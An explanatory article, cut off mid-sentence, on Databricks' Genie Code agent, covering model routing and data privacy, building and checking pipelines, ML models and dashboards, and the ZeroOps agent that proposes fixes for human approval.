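Genie Code keeps working in a chat when the user switches to another, according to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*. This is true in both the side panel and the full-page view. The full-page view opens notebooks and files beside the chat as the agent edits them.

In March, Microsoft told notebook users to stay on the browser tab where the agent was working. Databricks now asks them only to keep the tab open, but it still warns that the agent stops working on a dashboard if the user switches tabs. For work that should run unattended, users can use scheduled tasks, which Databricks' *July 2026* (2026) announced in Beta on 23 July.

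Databricks doesn't explain what happens if two chats edit the same notebook. The Bosch consultant with more than 15 parallel conversations used different notebooks and other assets for them, which seems sensible. Users can also fork a chat at a chosen point. The analyst could, for example, return to the platform figures and investigate countries in a second chat without disturbing the first. Users can ask a quick side question with the command `/btw`.

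The effort setting has two levels. According to Databricks, Auto, the default, gives the highest quality for any task, and Low reduces the cost of simpler ones. The choice applies to the whole conversation. Databricks doesn't disclose whether Low means a smaller model, less reasoning or fewer checks, so users have to test which tasks it suits. Renaming a few columns is a safer first test than an open question such as why sign-ups fell.

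### Which models do the work

According to heise, Databricks said at launch that Genie Code distributes tasks among several models and tools, choosing between proprietary frontier models, open-source models and custom models hosted on Databricks.

Databricks' *Partner-powered AI features* lists Azure OpenAI, OpenAI on Databricks and Anthropic on Databricks as the services used for Genie Code's agentic abilities. Databricks hosts the Anthropic endpoints within its own security perimeter. Genie Code's non-agentic features use only the two OpenAI services, and autocomplete runs on a model that Databricks hosts.

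Databricks hasn't published which model versions Genie Code uses, which tasks go to which model, or how it selects a model for each task. Users can't choose the model or bring their own, a Databricks employee told Mailendiran on the company's forum.

The most detailed account concerns Genie, the question-answering product. sysdesign-wiki's *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie* (2026) quotes Databricks as saying that Genie can use different models for planning, for its search sub-agents, and for writing code and judging results. An accurate but slow and expensive model may be worth using for the plan, though not for every search. An automatic method called GEPA then tunes the prompts. If Genie Code is built the same way, one model may have planned the sign-ups analysis and another written the SQL, but Databricks hasn't confirmed this.

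Customers therefore have no direct way to tell whether a change in quality comes from a new model, a new routing rule or their own settings.

### Turning off the partner models

One setting, which Databricks turns on by default, controls whether Genie Code may use the OpenAI and Anthropic services. With the setting off, Genie Code runs on a model that Databricks selects and hosts, such as OpenAI's open model GPT OSS.

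Genie Code can then still write or explain code, but it can no longer plan a task and carry it out. The analyst could ask for a query that counts weekly sign-ups, but would have to run it, ask for help with the date error, and request each further query separately.

Some organisations keep the setting off because they handle regulated data. On 30 July, Databricks made Genie Code available without partner models to workspaces configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It has since extended this to some other compliance standards in certain regions. Its documentation is inconsistent about which features these customers can use. The dashboard page states that dashboard authoring works for them on Databricks-hosted models, while the page on partner-powered features lists the agentic abilities as unavailable. A hospital that needs the dashboard agent may want to test it before relying on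 it.

Databricks is also removing the switch for partner models. Where these models are on, administrators can no longer turn them off in the settings page, but for now they can still do so through an API. Once the removal is complete, they will have to ask their Databricks account team. Existing choices stay as they are.

A user who doesn't know about the setting can mistake losing the agent for a sudden drop in quality. This may have happened to the team of data engineers behind *Genie Code severely regressed over the past 2 days* (Abeard1, 2026), a post on Databricks' forum. The team said it had changed nothing, but starting around 21 April, Genie Code no longer found tables it used to find, gave generic or wrong code and wouldn't edit notebooks. A Databricks employee asked whether the partner-powered features were off, since the hosted models don't support Agent mode. Abeard1 replied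 that this matched the symptoms exactly and went to check with an administrator, but didn't report back in the thread.

The suggestion is plausible, but nobody confirmed it, and it doesn't easily explain the whole complaint. Abeard1 said Genie Code used to autocomplete correctly, but according to Databricks' current documentation, autocomplete uses a Databricks-hosted model whether the setting is on or off. A model or product update, which Abeard1 also asked about, could have caused at least part of the problem.

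### What the models receive

Genie Code has to send some of the customer's information to a model. According to Databricks' overview of Genie Code, this includes the prompt, any error messages and the context that the agent gathers automatically: the code the user is working on, earlier questions, favourite tables, and the names and descriptions of tables and columns. When the partner models are turned on, Genie Code also sends samples of table data and the output of notebook cells.

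The samples and outputs matter most for privacy because they can contain customer records. In the sign-ups example, Genie Code needed to see a few values of `created_at` to repair the query. If the rows it read had also contained email addresses, those could have gone to the model too. Unity Catalog permissions still apply, but they don't withhold sensitive data that the user is allowed to see.

Databricks says its model partners don't store prompts or responses, even to monitor for abuse. However, its list of supported models includes a note that cached data from GPT-5.5 prompts can stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. It isn't known whether Genie Code uses that model.

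Databricks says it doesn't use customers' data, prompts or responses to train "generative foundation models that Databricks makes available for use by third parties". Read literally, this doesn't cover other kinds of model, such as one that ranks search results inside Databricks' own products. Databricks doesn't say that it trains such models on customer data, but a customer who wants to rule this out can check its contract.

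Databricks stores Genie Code's chat history in the same place as other notebook content, and administrators can open a chat if they have a direct link to it. On 5 November, Databricks (2026) added a Beta feature that exports Genie Code's activity to a table in the customer's Unity Catalog. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and at first only the table's owner can query the table. According to Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table*, the records include prompts, responses and tool calls. A company can use them to reconstruct how the agent reached a wrong figure, but it can also use them to read what its employees asked.

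## Building pipelines, models and dashboards

Pipelines, models and dashboards stay in use with data that didn't exist when Genie Code wrote them. A mistake in them repeats until somebody notices, whereas the answer to a question like the one about sign-ups has to be right only once.

### A pipeline for card transactions

Suppose a company receives 1,000 card transactions from its payment processor and wants a table of daily totals. Of these, 30 are second copies of other transactions, and 20 others have a blank amount. The company doesn't know this yet. An engineer opens the Lakeflow Pipelines Editor and gives Genie Code this prompt:

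> Build a medallion pipeline from the JSON files in `/Volumes/payments/landing/`. Drop transactions without a valid amount, and make a gold table of daily totals.

In the common "medallion" layout, bronze tables hold raw data, silver tables hold cleaned data and gold tables hold the figures people use.

Genie Code may first ask what counts as a valid amount. Some processors record refunds as negative amounts, and a rule that amounts must be above zero would remove them all. Here refunds arrive in a separate file, so the engineer accepts the rule. Genie Code then writes a file for each table:

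```sql
-- bronze_transactions.sql
CREATE OR REFRESH STREAMING TABLE bronze_transactions
AS SELECT *, current_timestamp() AS loaded_at
FROM STREAM read_files('/Volumes/payments/landing/', format => 'json');

-- silver_transactions.sql
CREATE OR REFRESH MATERIALIZED VIEW silver_transactions (
  CONSTRAINT valid_amount
  EXPECT (amount IS NOT NULL AND amount > 0) ON VIOLATION DROP ROW
)
AS SELECT transaction_id, card_id, amount, paid_at
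FROM bronze_transactions;

-- gold_daily_totals.sql
CREATE OR REFRESH MATERIALIZED VIEW gold_daily_totals
AS SELECT date(paid_at) AS day, count(*) AS transactions, sum(amount) AS total
FROM silver_transactions
GROUP BY date(paid_at);
```

The bronze table is a streaming table, which reads each new file once. The other two are materialized views, stored query results that Databricks updates when the source data changes. Lakeflow works out the order of the tables from the `FROM` lines.

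The `CONSTRAINT` line is a data quality rule, which Databricks calls an expectation. Genie Code shows the proposed changes to each file, and the engineer can review them one by one or all together at the end. After a dry run finds no errors, a full test run fills the tables. The bronze table has 1,000 rows and the silver table has 980, which matches the 20 dropped rows recorded in the log.

The 30 duplicates are still there. According to Databricks' *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations*, an expectation checks one record at a time, and a duplicate with a valid amount passes. The engineer remembers that the processor sometimes sends transactions twice and asks Genie Code to check for this. The usual method is an extra table that counts the rows for each `transaction_id` and fails if any count is above one. It fails, and a query finds 30 IDs that appear twice. Genie Code proposes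 a change of one word:

```diff
-AS SELECT transaction_id, card_id, amount, paid_at
+AS SELECT DISTINCT transaction_id, card_id, amount, paid_at
```

The silver table now has 950 rows, and the gold table looks like this:

| Day | Transactions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 310 | €12,400 |
| 2 October | 330 | €13,860 |
| 3 October | 310 | €12,090 |

The engineer has to run the whole pipeline to see these figures. Running a single file would be faster, but Databricks' *Develop and debug ETL pipelines with the Lakeflow Pipelines Editor* warns that tables from other files then keep their most recent stored contents. Running only the gold file would still use the old silver table with 980 rows.

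### Choosing the quality rules

An expectation can do one of three things with a bad record, and Genie Code has to pick one for each rule. For the 20 blank amounts, the choice has these effects:

| Action | Silver table | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Warn (the default) | 970 rows, including the 20 | The number of bad rows |
| Drop | 950 rows | The number of dropped rows |
| Fail | No update | An error, often with the record that caused it |

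With a warning, the totals in euros would still be right, because SQL ignores blank values when it sums a column, but the transaction counts would be 20 too high. Dropping the rows removes the blanks, but the 20 customers may really have paid. If a new card terminal writes its amounts to a different column, the rule will remove every sale from that terminal, and the daily totals will be too low. Somebody should therefore check the dropped rows before accepting the rule. Databricks' *Expectation recommendations and advanced patterns* describes how to quarantine bad records, which means keeping them separate for later inspection.

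*Building Production-Ready SDP Pipelines with Genie Code*, a guide by the Databricks employee shwetav1407, builds a similar pipeline for online orders. The code it presents as typical of Genie Code drops any order without a price, but stops the whole update of the silver table if a single order lacks a shipping region. It also drops orders with quantities of 10,000 or more, so a large wholesale order would be missing from the revenue figures. These rules may suit a particular shop, but someone who knows the shop has to decide.

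The same example probably contains an error in its gold table. The code calculates "average order value" by averaging the rows, but each row is one product within an order. For an order of two products priced at €30 and €70, it returns €50 instead of €100. The code runs, passes every rule and produces a believable number. An engineer would find the error by working out two or three orders by hand.

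shwetav1407 also suggests asking Genie Code to study the bronze data and propose rules that fit it. This is a quick way to find odd values. However, if a fault was already present when Genie Code looked, the proposed rules may treat it as normal.

Genie Code can also build pipelines for documents, for example to extract the supplier, date and total from scanned invoices. Quality rules help even less here, because an amount misread as €1,800 instead of €1,300 would still pass a check that totals are above zero. People therefore need to compare a sample of the results with the original invoices.

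### Corrections and recalculation

`DISTINCT` removes a duplicate transaction only if both copies are identical. Suppose the processor sends transaction 417 for €50 and later resends it with the amount corrected to €30. The silver table would keep both versions, and the gold table would count €80.

Change data capture, called AUTO CDC in Lakeflow, solves this by treating the second record as a replacement for the first. The code specifies the column that identifies a record, here `transaction_id`, and a column that orders the versions, such as the time of the correction. Lakeflow then keeps the €30 version even if it arrives before the €50 one. It can also keep the full history, which is useful when an auditor asks what the company's records showed on a certain date.

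Genie Code writes AUTO CDC code on request, according to Oshri and colleagues. The code is only a few lines long but easy to get wrong. If Genie Code orders versions of a record by arrival time, a delayed old version will overwrite a newer one. Deletions need their own instruction, which is missing from shwetav1407's example for customer records. Without it, AUTO CDC treats a deletion as an update, and the customer stays in the table. A good test includes a new record, a late correction and a deletion.

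The correction to transaction 417 affects the total for only one day. An incremental refresh processes only the changes since the last update, while a full recomputation reruns the query on all the data. Both give the same result. The difference in cost is trivial with 1,000 rows but can be large with a billion. If the query supports incremental refresh, Databricks picks whichever method it estimates to be cheaper. According to Databricks, pipelines on classic compute, where the customer configures the machines, always recompute everything.

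Engineers may not notice that a pipeline has stopped refreshing incrementally, because the results stay the same. Pravas007, a Databricks employee, warns on the company's forum that a small edit to a query can cause this and that the first sign may be a higher bill. Teams can now add a refresh policy to a materialized view to control how strictly Databricks enforces incremental refresh.

According to Databricks, Genie Code can look up why a view is recomputing in full, rewrite the query and point out obstacles that rewriting won't remove. The engineer should check that the new query returns the same rows as the old one. Sometimes the cause is in an earlier step. Databricks counts a changed row as a deletion plus an insertion, so the correction to transaction 417 makes two changes. A nightly program that deletes and reloads all 1,000 rows could make 2,000 changes, even if only one amount is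 different. Recomputing everything may then take less processing than applying the changes, however well Genie Code writes the query.

A full refresh is more drastic than a full recomputation. It resets the pipeline's record of which files it has read, so the bronze table starts again from whatever is in the landing folder. If the company deletes old files after a month, the rebuilt table will contain only the last month's transactions. Before allowing a full refresh, the engineer needs to check that the source still has the complete history.

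### Schedules and dependencies

So far the engineer has started every run by hand. To automate this, they can ask Genie Code for a job that runs every morning at five. Oshri and colleagues write that Genie Code sets up the tasks, dependencies and schedule from such a description, and later changes or repairs them from further descriptions.

The dependencies need some thought. If the check for duplicates is in the same pipeline as the gold table, it won't protect the gold table. In a scheduled pipeline, a failed check stops only its own table, and the other tables still update. The engineer would get an error message while the finance department looked at totals that counted 30 transactions twice. Databricks recommends putting the check and the later steps in separate pipelines and connecting them with a job:

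```yaml
tasks:
  - task_key: clean_and_check
    pipeline_task:
      pipeline_id: ${resources.pipelines.clean_and_check.id}
  - task_key: build_totals
    depends_on:
      - task_key: clean_and_check
    pipeline_task:
      pipeline_id: ${resources.pipelines.build_totals.id}
```

Now `build_totals` runs only if `clean_and_check` succeeds. An engineer who asks for "a duplicate check" may get either design, so it is worth checking which one Genie Code chose.

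A scheduled job can also miss late data. If the processor's file usually arrives at 4:30 but one day arrives at 5:20, the 5:00 run will succeed without it, and no quality rule will fail because there are no bad rows. The engineer can ask for a job that waits for the file, or for a check that the previous day has a plausible number of transactions. They should also check the time zone, since a job set for 5:00 in the wrong zone may run before the day's data is complete.

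### From a test copy to production

A team needs to test changes without touching production tables, such as those the finance department uses. In March, Databricks said that Genie Code accounts for the differences between staging and production. Based on what Databricks has published since, it does this most concretely through Declarative Automation Bundles.

A bundle is a project folder that contains the pipeline's code and files describing its jobs, settings and destinations. Teams keep it in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. A bundle can have several targets, such as development, staging and production. In development, each engineer can write to a personal schema, a separate area for their own tables. Databricks' *Develop Declarative Automation Bundles* describes the usual order as a personal development workspace, then staging, then production.

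Genie Code can add jobs and pipelines to a bundle, change the settings, validate the result and deploy it to a target. Validation checks that the settings have the right form. It would catch a misspelled setting, but not a missing `DISTINCT`, so it can't replace a test with realistic data. The test also needs enough data, because a staging copy with only 50 of the 1,000 transactions might well contain no duplicates.

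Adding an existing pipeline to a bundle requires particular care, because the user chooses whether development or production deployments will update the original. Databricks' *Author bundles in the workspace* describes a third option, which creates a copy and leaves the original unchanged. If the original is the live pipeline and the user picks development, an ordinary test deployment will change it. Before each deployment, a dialog shows the target and the validation results. Databricks warns that deploying a bundle runs code as the current user, so an engineer with access to production should read the code first.

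In production mode, people have to change a bundle's jobs and pipelines through its files because they can't edit them in the Databricks interface. If the team requires a second person to approve changes in Git, that person sees Genie Code's work in the same form as a colleague's. This review is probably the best place to catch a mistake, provided the reviewer also asks for the test results.

### Moving pipelines from other tools

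Many companies already have working pipelines in other software. dbt is a tool for defining tables in SQL files, and Informatica sells older products in which engineers mostly build pipelines by connecting boxes on a screen. Genie Code can convert projects from both into Lakeflow pipelines, a feature that is still in Beta. The user uploads the project, creates an empty pipeline and tells Genie Code where the files are. According to Databricks, the migration then works as follows:

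1. Genie Code reads the project to find its tables, transformations and dependencies.
2. It asks for anything it needs from the user, such as whether to write SQL or Python.
3. It builds an intermediate representation, which is a description of the pipeline's logic that doesn't depend on the original tool.
4. It converts this description into Lakeflow code.
5. It validates the code, repairs what is wrong and repeats this until the pipeline is correct.

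For example, an Informatica pipeline may add a shop's name to each transaction. The intermediate representation might read "find the shop with this number", and the Lakeflow version would probably use a SQL join. But an Informatica lookup can be set to return only the first match, while a join returns every match. If the list of shops contains shop 12 twice, the new pipeline will run without an error but count each of that shop's transactions twice.

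Databricks doesn't explain how Genie Code decides that a migrated pipeline is correct. It advises users to confirm that the results match the original pipeline's before relying on them, which is sensible because checking only the code can miss differences that depend on the data.

Companies use Genie Migrate instead for SQL from other databases, such as Oracle, Snowflake and Microsoft's SQL Server. Databricks' *Convert SQL scripts and ETL pipelines with Genie Migrate* explains that Genie Code converts up to 500 files per run, using subagents that work in parallel. Each subagent checks that the new code runs and keeps the original business logic, such as joins and filters. Genie Migrate also accepts Informatica PowerCenter projects but turns them into notebooks, so a company that wants Lakeflow pipelines should use the other route.

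These checks can miss small differences between databases. In SQL Server, 5 divided by 2 is 2 if both numbers are integers, but in Databricks it is 2.5. A good converter will handle this case, but code that has grown over twenty years contains many less familiar ones.

There is little public evidence on how well the conversion works. In *Convert proprietary code to open ANSI SQL with Genie Code*, Brito describes a Databricks trial on eight files. Six converted successfully, and two needed a person to review how they named a stored procedure. Eight files are too few to estimate a success rate, and Brito doesn't report whether the converted code returned the same data as the original. Automated tools for comparing migrated data with its source were only planned.

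Databricks also offers the dbt and Informatica migration through Switch, a converter that uses language models. Databricks Labs' *Switch* labels it experimental and notes that its output may need manual adjustments. The consultancy CROZ tested a related Databricks converter, not Genie Code itself, on Informatica pipelines from a real migration, then used its own language model tool to fill the remaining gaps in the conversion.

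The safest test is to run the old and new pipelines on the same data, away from production. Databricks suggests comparing row counts and important totals. In the card example, both versions should produce 950 silver rows and the same three daily totals. Comparing individual transactions is better still, because one error that adds €40 and another that removes €40 leave the total unchanged. The test data should include difficult cases such as late corrections, because versions that handle those cases differently may still agree on simpler data.

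### Machine learning models

Now suppose the company wants to predict which card transactions are fraudulent. Databricks' *Build end-to-end ML workflows with Genie Code* (3 December 2026) covers the whole process, from features and training to deployment, automation and monitoring.

The features might include the amount, the time of day and the number of purchases made with the same card in the past hour. Genie Code can write the code that calculates them. According to *What's New in the AI Platform* (Sundaresan and Del Balso, 2026), it reuses any calculations that the team already has in production. This saves work and makes it less likely that two models will define "the past hour" differently.

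Genie Code then trains several models with different settings and records each attempt, or run, in MLflow. Suppose the test data has 100,000 transactions, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the runs come out like this:

| Run | Accuracy | Frauds found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99.8% | 150 | 150 |
| C | 99.99% | 198 | 8 |

Run A is useless because it labels every transaction as honest, but it is still right 99,800 times out of 100,000. Run B finds three quarters of the frauds and has the same accuracy, because its 50 missed frauds and 150 false alarms also add up to 200 errors. When one outcome is rare, a problem called class imbalance, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects that outcome.

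Genie Code corrects for class imbalance, according to Powell and colleagues, though they don't describe the method. One common method is to train the model on extra copies of the fraudulent transactions. But the test data must keep the real proportion of frauds, or the number of false alarms will look much too low. Users can also influence which metrics Genie Code reports. An example prompt from Databricks asks for accuracy and AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUC would reveal the problem with Run A, but the company also needs to know how many alerts its staff must check each day.

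Run C looks excellent, which should make the data scientist suspicious. Suppose one of its features is the number of chargebacks on the card, meaning payments that the bank reversed after the customer complained. If Genie Code calculated this number from today's data, the count for a fraudulent payment in March would include the chargeback that the fraud caused in April. The model would have learned from information that won't exist when a new payment comes in, so it may perform worse than Run B in live use.

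This mistake is called leakage. Sundaresan and Del Balso list it among the questions that general coding agents can't settle without close integration with the data platform. Integration does help, because lineage can show that a feature comes from the chargebacks table. But lineage doesn't show when the company learned each value, and they don't explain how Genie Code checks for leakage. A person who knows the business should check whether each feature's value would have been available at the moment of payment. Testing the model on later months than those used for training is also good practice, but it won't expose this error if the later months contain the same kind of chargeback data.

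Even without leakage, the best of forty runs is likely to look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. The team can hold out a final set of transactions that neither Genie Code nor the data scientist uses until they have chosen a model.

Genie Code can register the chosen model in Unity Catalog, which stores its versions and controls who may use them. MLflow's record of the model can include the data, code and software environment used to build it, according to Databricks' *Machine learning lifecycle*. Genie Code can then deploy the model to a serving endpoint, which the company's payment software calls for each new transaction. Powell and colleagues quote Radu Dragusin, an engineer at the manufacturer Danfoss, as saying that his team used Genie Code for all these steps, from raw data to a live endpoint.

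At this stage, the company still needs to check whether the live features match those used in training. If the model learned from complete hourly counts but the live system updates its counts only every ten minutes, the model will miss a rapid series of purchases. The company can test for a mismatch by sending the same transactions through the training and live systems and comparing the features.

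The company also has to decide how certain the model must be before the software blocks a payment. With Run B, half of the blocked customers would be honest. Sending the alerts to staff instead would avoid turning these customers away, but it would cost more in wages and delay the detection of some frauds. Genie Code can calculate the effects of different thresholds, but the company has to choose which errors it prefers. Before switching, the company can also run the new model beside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new model's predictions.

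### Dashboards

Finally, the finance department wants to see the daily totals. When someone creates a dashboard, Genie Code appears in the middle of the empty page. The engineer might ask it for a line chart of daily sales from `@gold_daily_totals`, the number of transactions in large figures above the chart, and a date filter. Databricks says Genie Code can also add titles, descriptions and a company logo. The command "Beautify this dashboard" changes the colours, spacing and layout, and the user can undo this.

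Dashboards are the easiest of the three products to make and to look at, but their errors reach the most people. Each chart has its own query, so two charts on the same page may use different tables. If the headline total comes from the bronze table and the line chart from the gold table, the dashboard could show 1,000 transactions at the top and 950 below. A careful reader might notice that mismatch, but few would notice an error if both charts used the bronze table, because the totals would match.

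Filters can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the engineer asks for a filter by shop. The gold table has no shop column, so Genie Code would have to create another dataset from an earlier table that has one. If it connects the filter to only one of the charts, a manager who selects the Hamburg shop will see Hamburg's transactions next to the whole company's sales. The engineer can check for this by selecting one shop and comparing every figure on the page with the results of a simple query.

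As with the weekly sign-ups, an incomplete period could make the chart misleading. The engineer can ask Genie Code to leave today out or clearly label it as incomplete.

A dashboard's text needs checking as carefully as its numbers. Genie Code might title a chart "Revenue" when the chart shows only card payments, before refunds. Users can also ask for a text box that explains the main findings. A sentence such as "Sales rose 12% this week" may be wrong a week later, when the charts have changed but the text hasn't. Before sharing the dashboard, the engineer should show it to someone in finance who knows roughly what last month's total was.

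## Monitoring and repairing systems in production

In its March press release, Databricks said that Genie Code already detected problems in automated pipelines, although customers couldn't yet use the background agents. Databricks also claimed that the agent analysed the traces of customers' AI applications to "fix hallucinations" (made-up answers) and adjusted computing resources automatically. Over the following months, Databricks released parts of what it had described, some of them in a different product.

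### Launch claims and release dates

In April, Oshri and colleagues described background work as a future feature. They expected Genie Code to respond to job failures, manage routine upgrades and resize clusters, the groups of machines that run the code. At the time, Genie Code helped with a failure when an engineer asked.

At the June summit, Databricks divided the work between ZeroOps and scheduled tasks in Genie Code. Scheduled tasks had been in Beta since July and became generally available on 1 September, according to Databricks' *September 2026* (2026). On 27 August, Databricks' *August 2026* (2026) announced a related Beta feature that runs Genie Code as one step of a Lakeflow job.

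The release status of ZeroOps is less clear. Aslam, Kats and colleagues, in *Introducing Genie ZeroOps*, announced a private preview "in the coming weeks", and the page for a summit session, Databricks' *Genie ZeroOps for Data Quality and Compliance at Scale*, gave the date as July. The September release notes don't mention it. By November, Databricks' documentation index, *Genie*, linked to pages on how ZeroOps works and how to set it up but didn't give its release stage, so customers will have to ask Databricks whether they can use it. According to the index, ZeroOps monitors jobs, pipelines and tables. The index doesn't list machine learning, which Aslam and colleagues had promised to support from the start of the preview, so that support may have come later or may still be missing.

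The other two claims from March match what customers got less closely. Genie Code can analyse the traces of an AI application, but Databricks' documentation for this gives prompts for a user to type. Users can now schedule these prompts, which comes closer to the original claim. On computing resources, Powell and colleagues wrote in June that Genie Code could find ways to optimise a running serving endpoint, but they described the product as mainly interactive.

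In a post about its service on Microsoft's cloud, Databricks described ZeroOps as "a fully autonomous execution layer" that provides infrastructure and tunes queries. Aslam and colleagues, however, describe an agent that proposes repairs and waits for approval. Their account is more detailed, and the summit pages and documentation agree with it.

### Three kinds of unattended work

An agent can now start work on Databricks without a user present in three ways:

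| | Scheduled task | Genie Code task in a job | Genie ZeroOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when | A set time arrives | The job reaches that step | Monitoring finds a problem |
| Works from | A prompt | A prompt, job parameters and the results of earlier steps | Logs, metrics, run history, lineage and code |
| Produces | A new chat | A chat, and an answer that later steps can use | An inbox entry with a cause and a proposed fix |
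| Place in the workflow | Separate from any job | One step of a job | Outside the systems it monitors |

A user can create a scheduled task by asking in chat, for example, "Every morning at 6 AM, summarize the status of my overnight jobs." According to Databricks' *Genie Code scheduled tasks*, each run is a full Genie Code session with the permissions of the user who created the task. If an overnight job is still running at 6 AM, the summary can't include its result. Users can share the chat from a run but not the task itself, so a team that relies on one engineer's morning summary may lose it when that engineer leaves. A run fails if the user has reached their usage limit.

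A Genie Code task in a job avoids the timing problem because it can wait for earlier steps to finish. Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs* explains that the prompt can include values from the job, such as the name of a table written by an earlier step. Later steps can use the agent's answer. For example, Genie Code could check the new totals in a card pipeline and answer "OK" or "CHECK", and the job could refresh the finance dashboard only after an "OK". But if the agent writes "The totals look OK" and the condition expects exactly "OK", the job will skip the refresh even though the agent found no problem. An SQL query is more predictable for a simple numerical check, so Genie Code is more useful for investigating what the query finds.

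Engineers can add Genie Code tasks only in the Jobs interface, where they can't edit a production bundle's jobs. A team that uses bundles would probably have to put its Genie Code tasks in a separate job.

Scheduled and job tasks always run with auto-approve on, so they can change tables or send messages without a person's approval. ZeroOps starts without a prompt but needs approval before it changes anything in production. The team chooses which assets it monitors and what it may do. ZeroOps is separate from the always-on Genie that Databricks launched in November, which also has an inbox but is meant for office work.

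### A failure without an error message

Suppose an American company has a card pipeline with bronze, silver and gold tables, like the one described earlier. Its payment processor normally sends a $40 purchase as `40.00`. On Wednesday, 11 November, the file with Tuesday's payments arrives with all amounts in cents, so the same purchase appears as `4000`. No job fails, because 4000 is a valid amount above zero. The daily figures now look like this:

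| Day | Transactions | Average amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 290 | $40 | $11,600 |
| Monday | 300 | $40 | $12,000 |
| Tuesday | 310 | $4,000 | $1,240,000 |

Anyone who knows the business would spot this problem on the dashboard. ZeroOps is supposed to find it before they do, using a four-step process: detect, assess, remediate and verify.

ZeroOps detects problems from the platform's logs and metrics and from measures of data quality. According to Databricks, the quality monitoring behind it learns a table's past patterns and flags anomalies such as stale data or missing rows. Neither applies here, since the file arrived on time and had about as many rows as usual. Catching this error requires data profiling, which examines the values in the column, for example their average.

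Databricks' health score for jobs, a separate feature in private preview, combines failed runs, unusual run times and, if the team turns them on, checks of the completeness and freshness of tables. Databricks' *Monitor job health (Private Preview)* states that the score leaves out data profiling, so the card job would probably still appear healthy, and nobody would have a reason to click the Diagnose button that starts Genie Code. Aslam and colleagues write that ZeroOps detects silent failures through quality metrics, but they don't list the metrics. The summit demonstration in Databricks' *Genie ZeroOps* used a silent drop in data, which is easier to detect if it changes the number of rows.

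The company can add its own rule, such as an alert when a day's average payment is more than three times the usual $40. This would easily catch Tuesday's error. But suppose only one card terminal had switched to cents, affecting 6 of 300 payments. The average would be about $119, just under the $120 limit, and the day's total of $35,760 might be mistaken for strong sales before Christmas. Counting payments above $1,000 would be a better check in that case.

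After detecting the problem, ZeroOps assesses it by tracing the data's lineage from the gold table back through the silver and bronze tables to the processor's files. Tuesday's average is already $4,000 in the bronze table, so the company's own calculations didn't cause the jump. ZeroOps also traces the lineage forward to the finance dashboard and to a fraud model that uses the amounts, and it shows the affected assets in a diagram.

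Lineage doesn't record why the processor's amounts changed, so the agent has to infer the reason from the data. The average is exactly a hundred times the usual one, and a subscription that costs $9.99 now appears as 999, so the processor most likely switched from dollars to cents. It may have announced the change in an email weeks ago, but the agent can use that information only if somebody put it where the agent can find it, such as in a Jira ticket.

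To remediate the problem, ZeroOps might change the silver table so that it divides the new amounts by 100:

```diff
-AS SELECT DISTINCT transaction_id, card_id, amount, paid_at
+AS SELECT DISTINCT transaction_id, card_id, paid_at,
+  CASE WHEN loaded_at >= '2026-11-11' THEN amount / 100 ELSE amount END AS amount
 FROM bronze_transactions;
```

The `loaded_at` column records when the pipeline read each row. It works better here than the payment date because a Monday payment that arrived late, in Wednesday's file, would also be in cents. The bronze table keeps the amounts as they arrived, so the next pipeline update can correct Tuesday's total.

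### Testing the fix on a shallow clone

Before proposing the change, ZeroOps can try it on real data in a sandbox, a separate test environment that uses shallow clones of tables. A Databricks table consists of data files and a record of which files belong to the current version. A shallow clone copies only the record, so it is quick to create and takes little storage, even for a very large table.

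Suppose the original table has 1,000 files. The clone initially points to the same 1,000 files. If a test changes rows in three of them, Databricks writes three new files, and the clone points to those instead of the old ones. The original table still points to the original 1,000 files, so the finance dashboard shows no change.

In the example, the test would show that Tuesday's total falls from $1,240,000 to $12,400 and that the other days stay the same.

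The clone protects the production tables from changes, but the test code works with real card data and might still send an email or call another company's system. The sandbox therefore has restricted permissions and network isolation, which Aslam and colleagues say prevent the code from reaching anything outside the sandbox.

ZeroOps tests some fixes in other ways. According to Databricks' *Agentic Data Engineering with Genie Code and Genie ZeroOps*, it also uses read-only checks and dry runs, and makes shallow copies when a test needs to write data. A dry run would catch a misspelled column name in the fix but wouldn't show whether the totals are right, so engineers should check which kind of test a validated fix has passed.

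Network isolation also limits what a test can show. Suppose the company's accounting software imports the daily total every morning. The sandbox can't contact that software, so the test can't show whether the software will accept a corrected figure for a day it has already imported. If it won't, the accounts will still contain the wrong total of $1,240,000 after the table is fixed, and somebody will have to correct them by hand.

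A test can also pass because the agent's fix and the test rest on the same wrong assumption. Suppose the company had started selling machinery on Tuesday, and the payments of around $4,000 were real. Dividing them by 100 would bring the total back to its usual level, so a test that compares the total with past weeks would pass. The company needs evidence from outside the pipeline, such as the amount the processor paid into its bank account.

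The proposed change has another fault that the test would probably miss. If an engineer later runs a full refresh, the pipeline will reread all the old files and give every row a new `loaded_at` time. The silver table will then divide the old dollar amounts by 100, and a $40 purchase from October will become 40 cents. A rule based on the date in the file's name would avoid this, though it would need an end date if the processor went back to dollars.

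ZeroOps puts the problem, its explanation and the proposed fix in an inbox sorted by severity. An engineer can ask for changes before approving the fix. The fix then becomes a pull request, a proposed change to the team's code that colleagues can review in Git. Aslam and colleagues promise that ZeroOps applies exactly the fix that was tested, but the data may change while the fix waits for approval.

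The protection the approval gives depends on what the engineer checks. Databricks advertised a demonstration in which a data engineer fixes a broken revenue dashboard in two minutes. That is long enough to read a small code change, but probably not to ask the processor what happened.

ZeroOps also looks for personal data in tables that lack protection and proposes policies that restrict access to it. A person has to approve these too.

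### Models that get worse

A machine learning model can start making bad predictions even if all the pipelines are working. For example, a fraud model may have learned that thieves make a few large purchases. If thieves switch to many small ones, the model will keep producing scores but miss more fraud. Data scientists call this model drift.

Other problems can look like drift. After the processor switched to cents, the fraud model would treat a $15 lunch as a $1,500 purchase and might raise far more alarms. The right remedy is to correct the amounts, because a model retrained on the wrong ones could fail as soon as somebody fixed the pipeline.

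When a new model is needed, ZeroOps trains a candidate on corrected features, according to Aslam and colleagues. It tests the candidate with the same evaluation suite and criteria used for the current model, and shows it to the team only if it is measurably better. The team can then gradually send the candidate more live traffic before it replaces the current model.

Using the same tests makes the comparison fair, but the tests may be out of date. Suppose each model raises 150 false alarms, and each set of test data contains 200 frauds:

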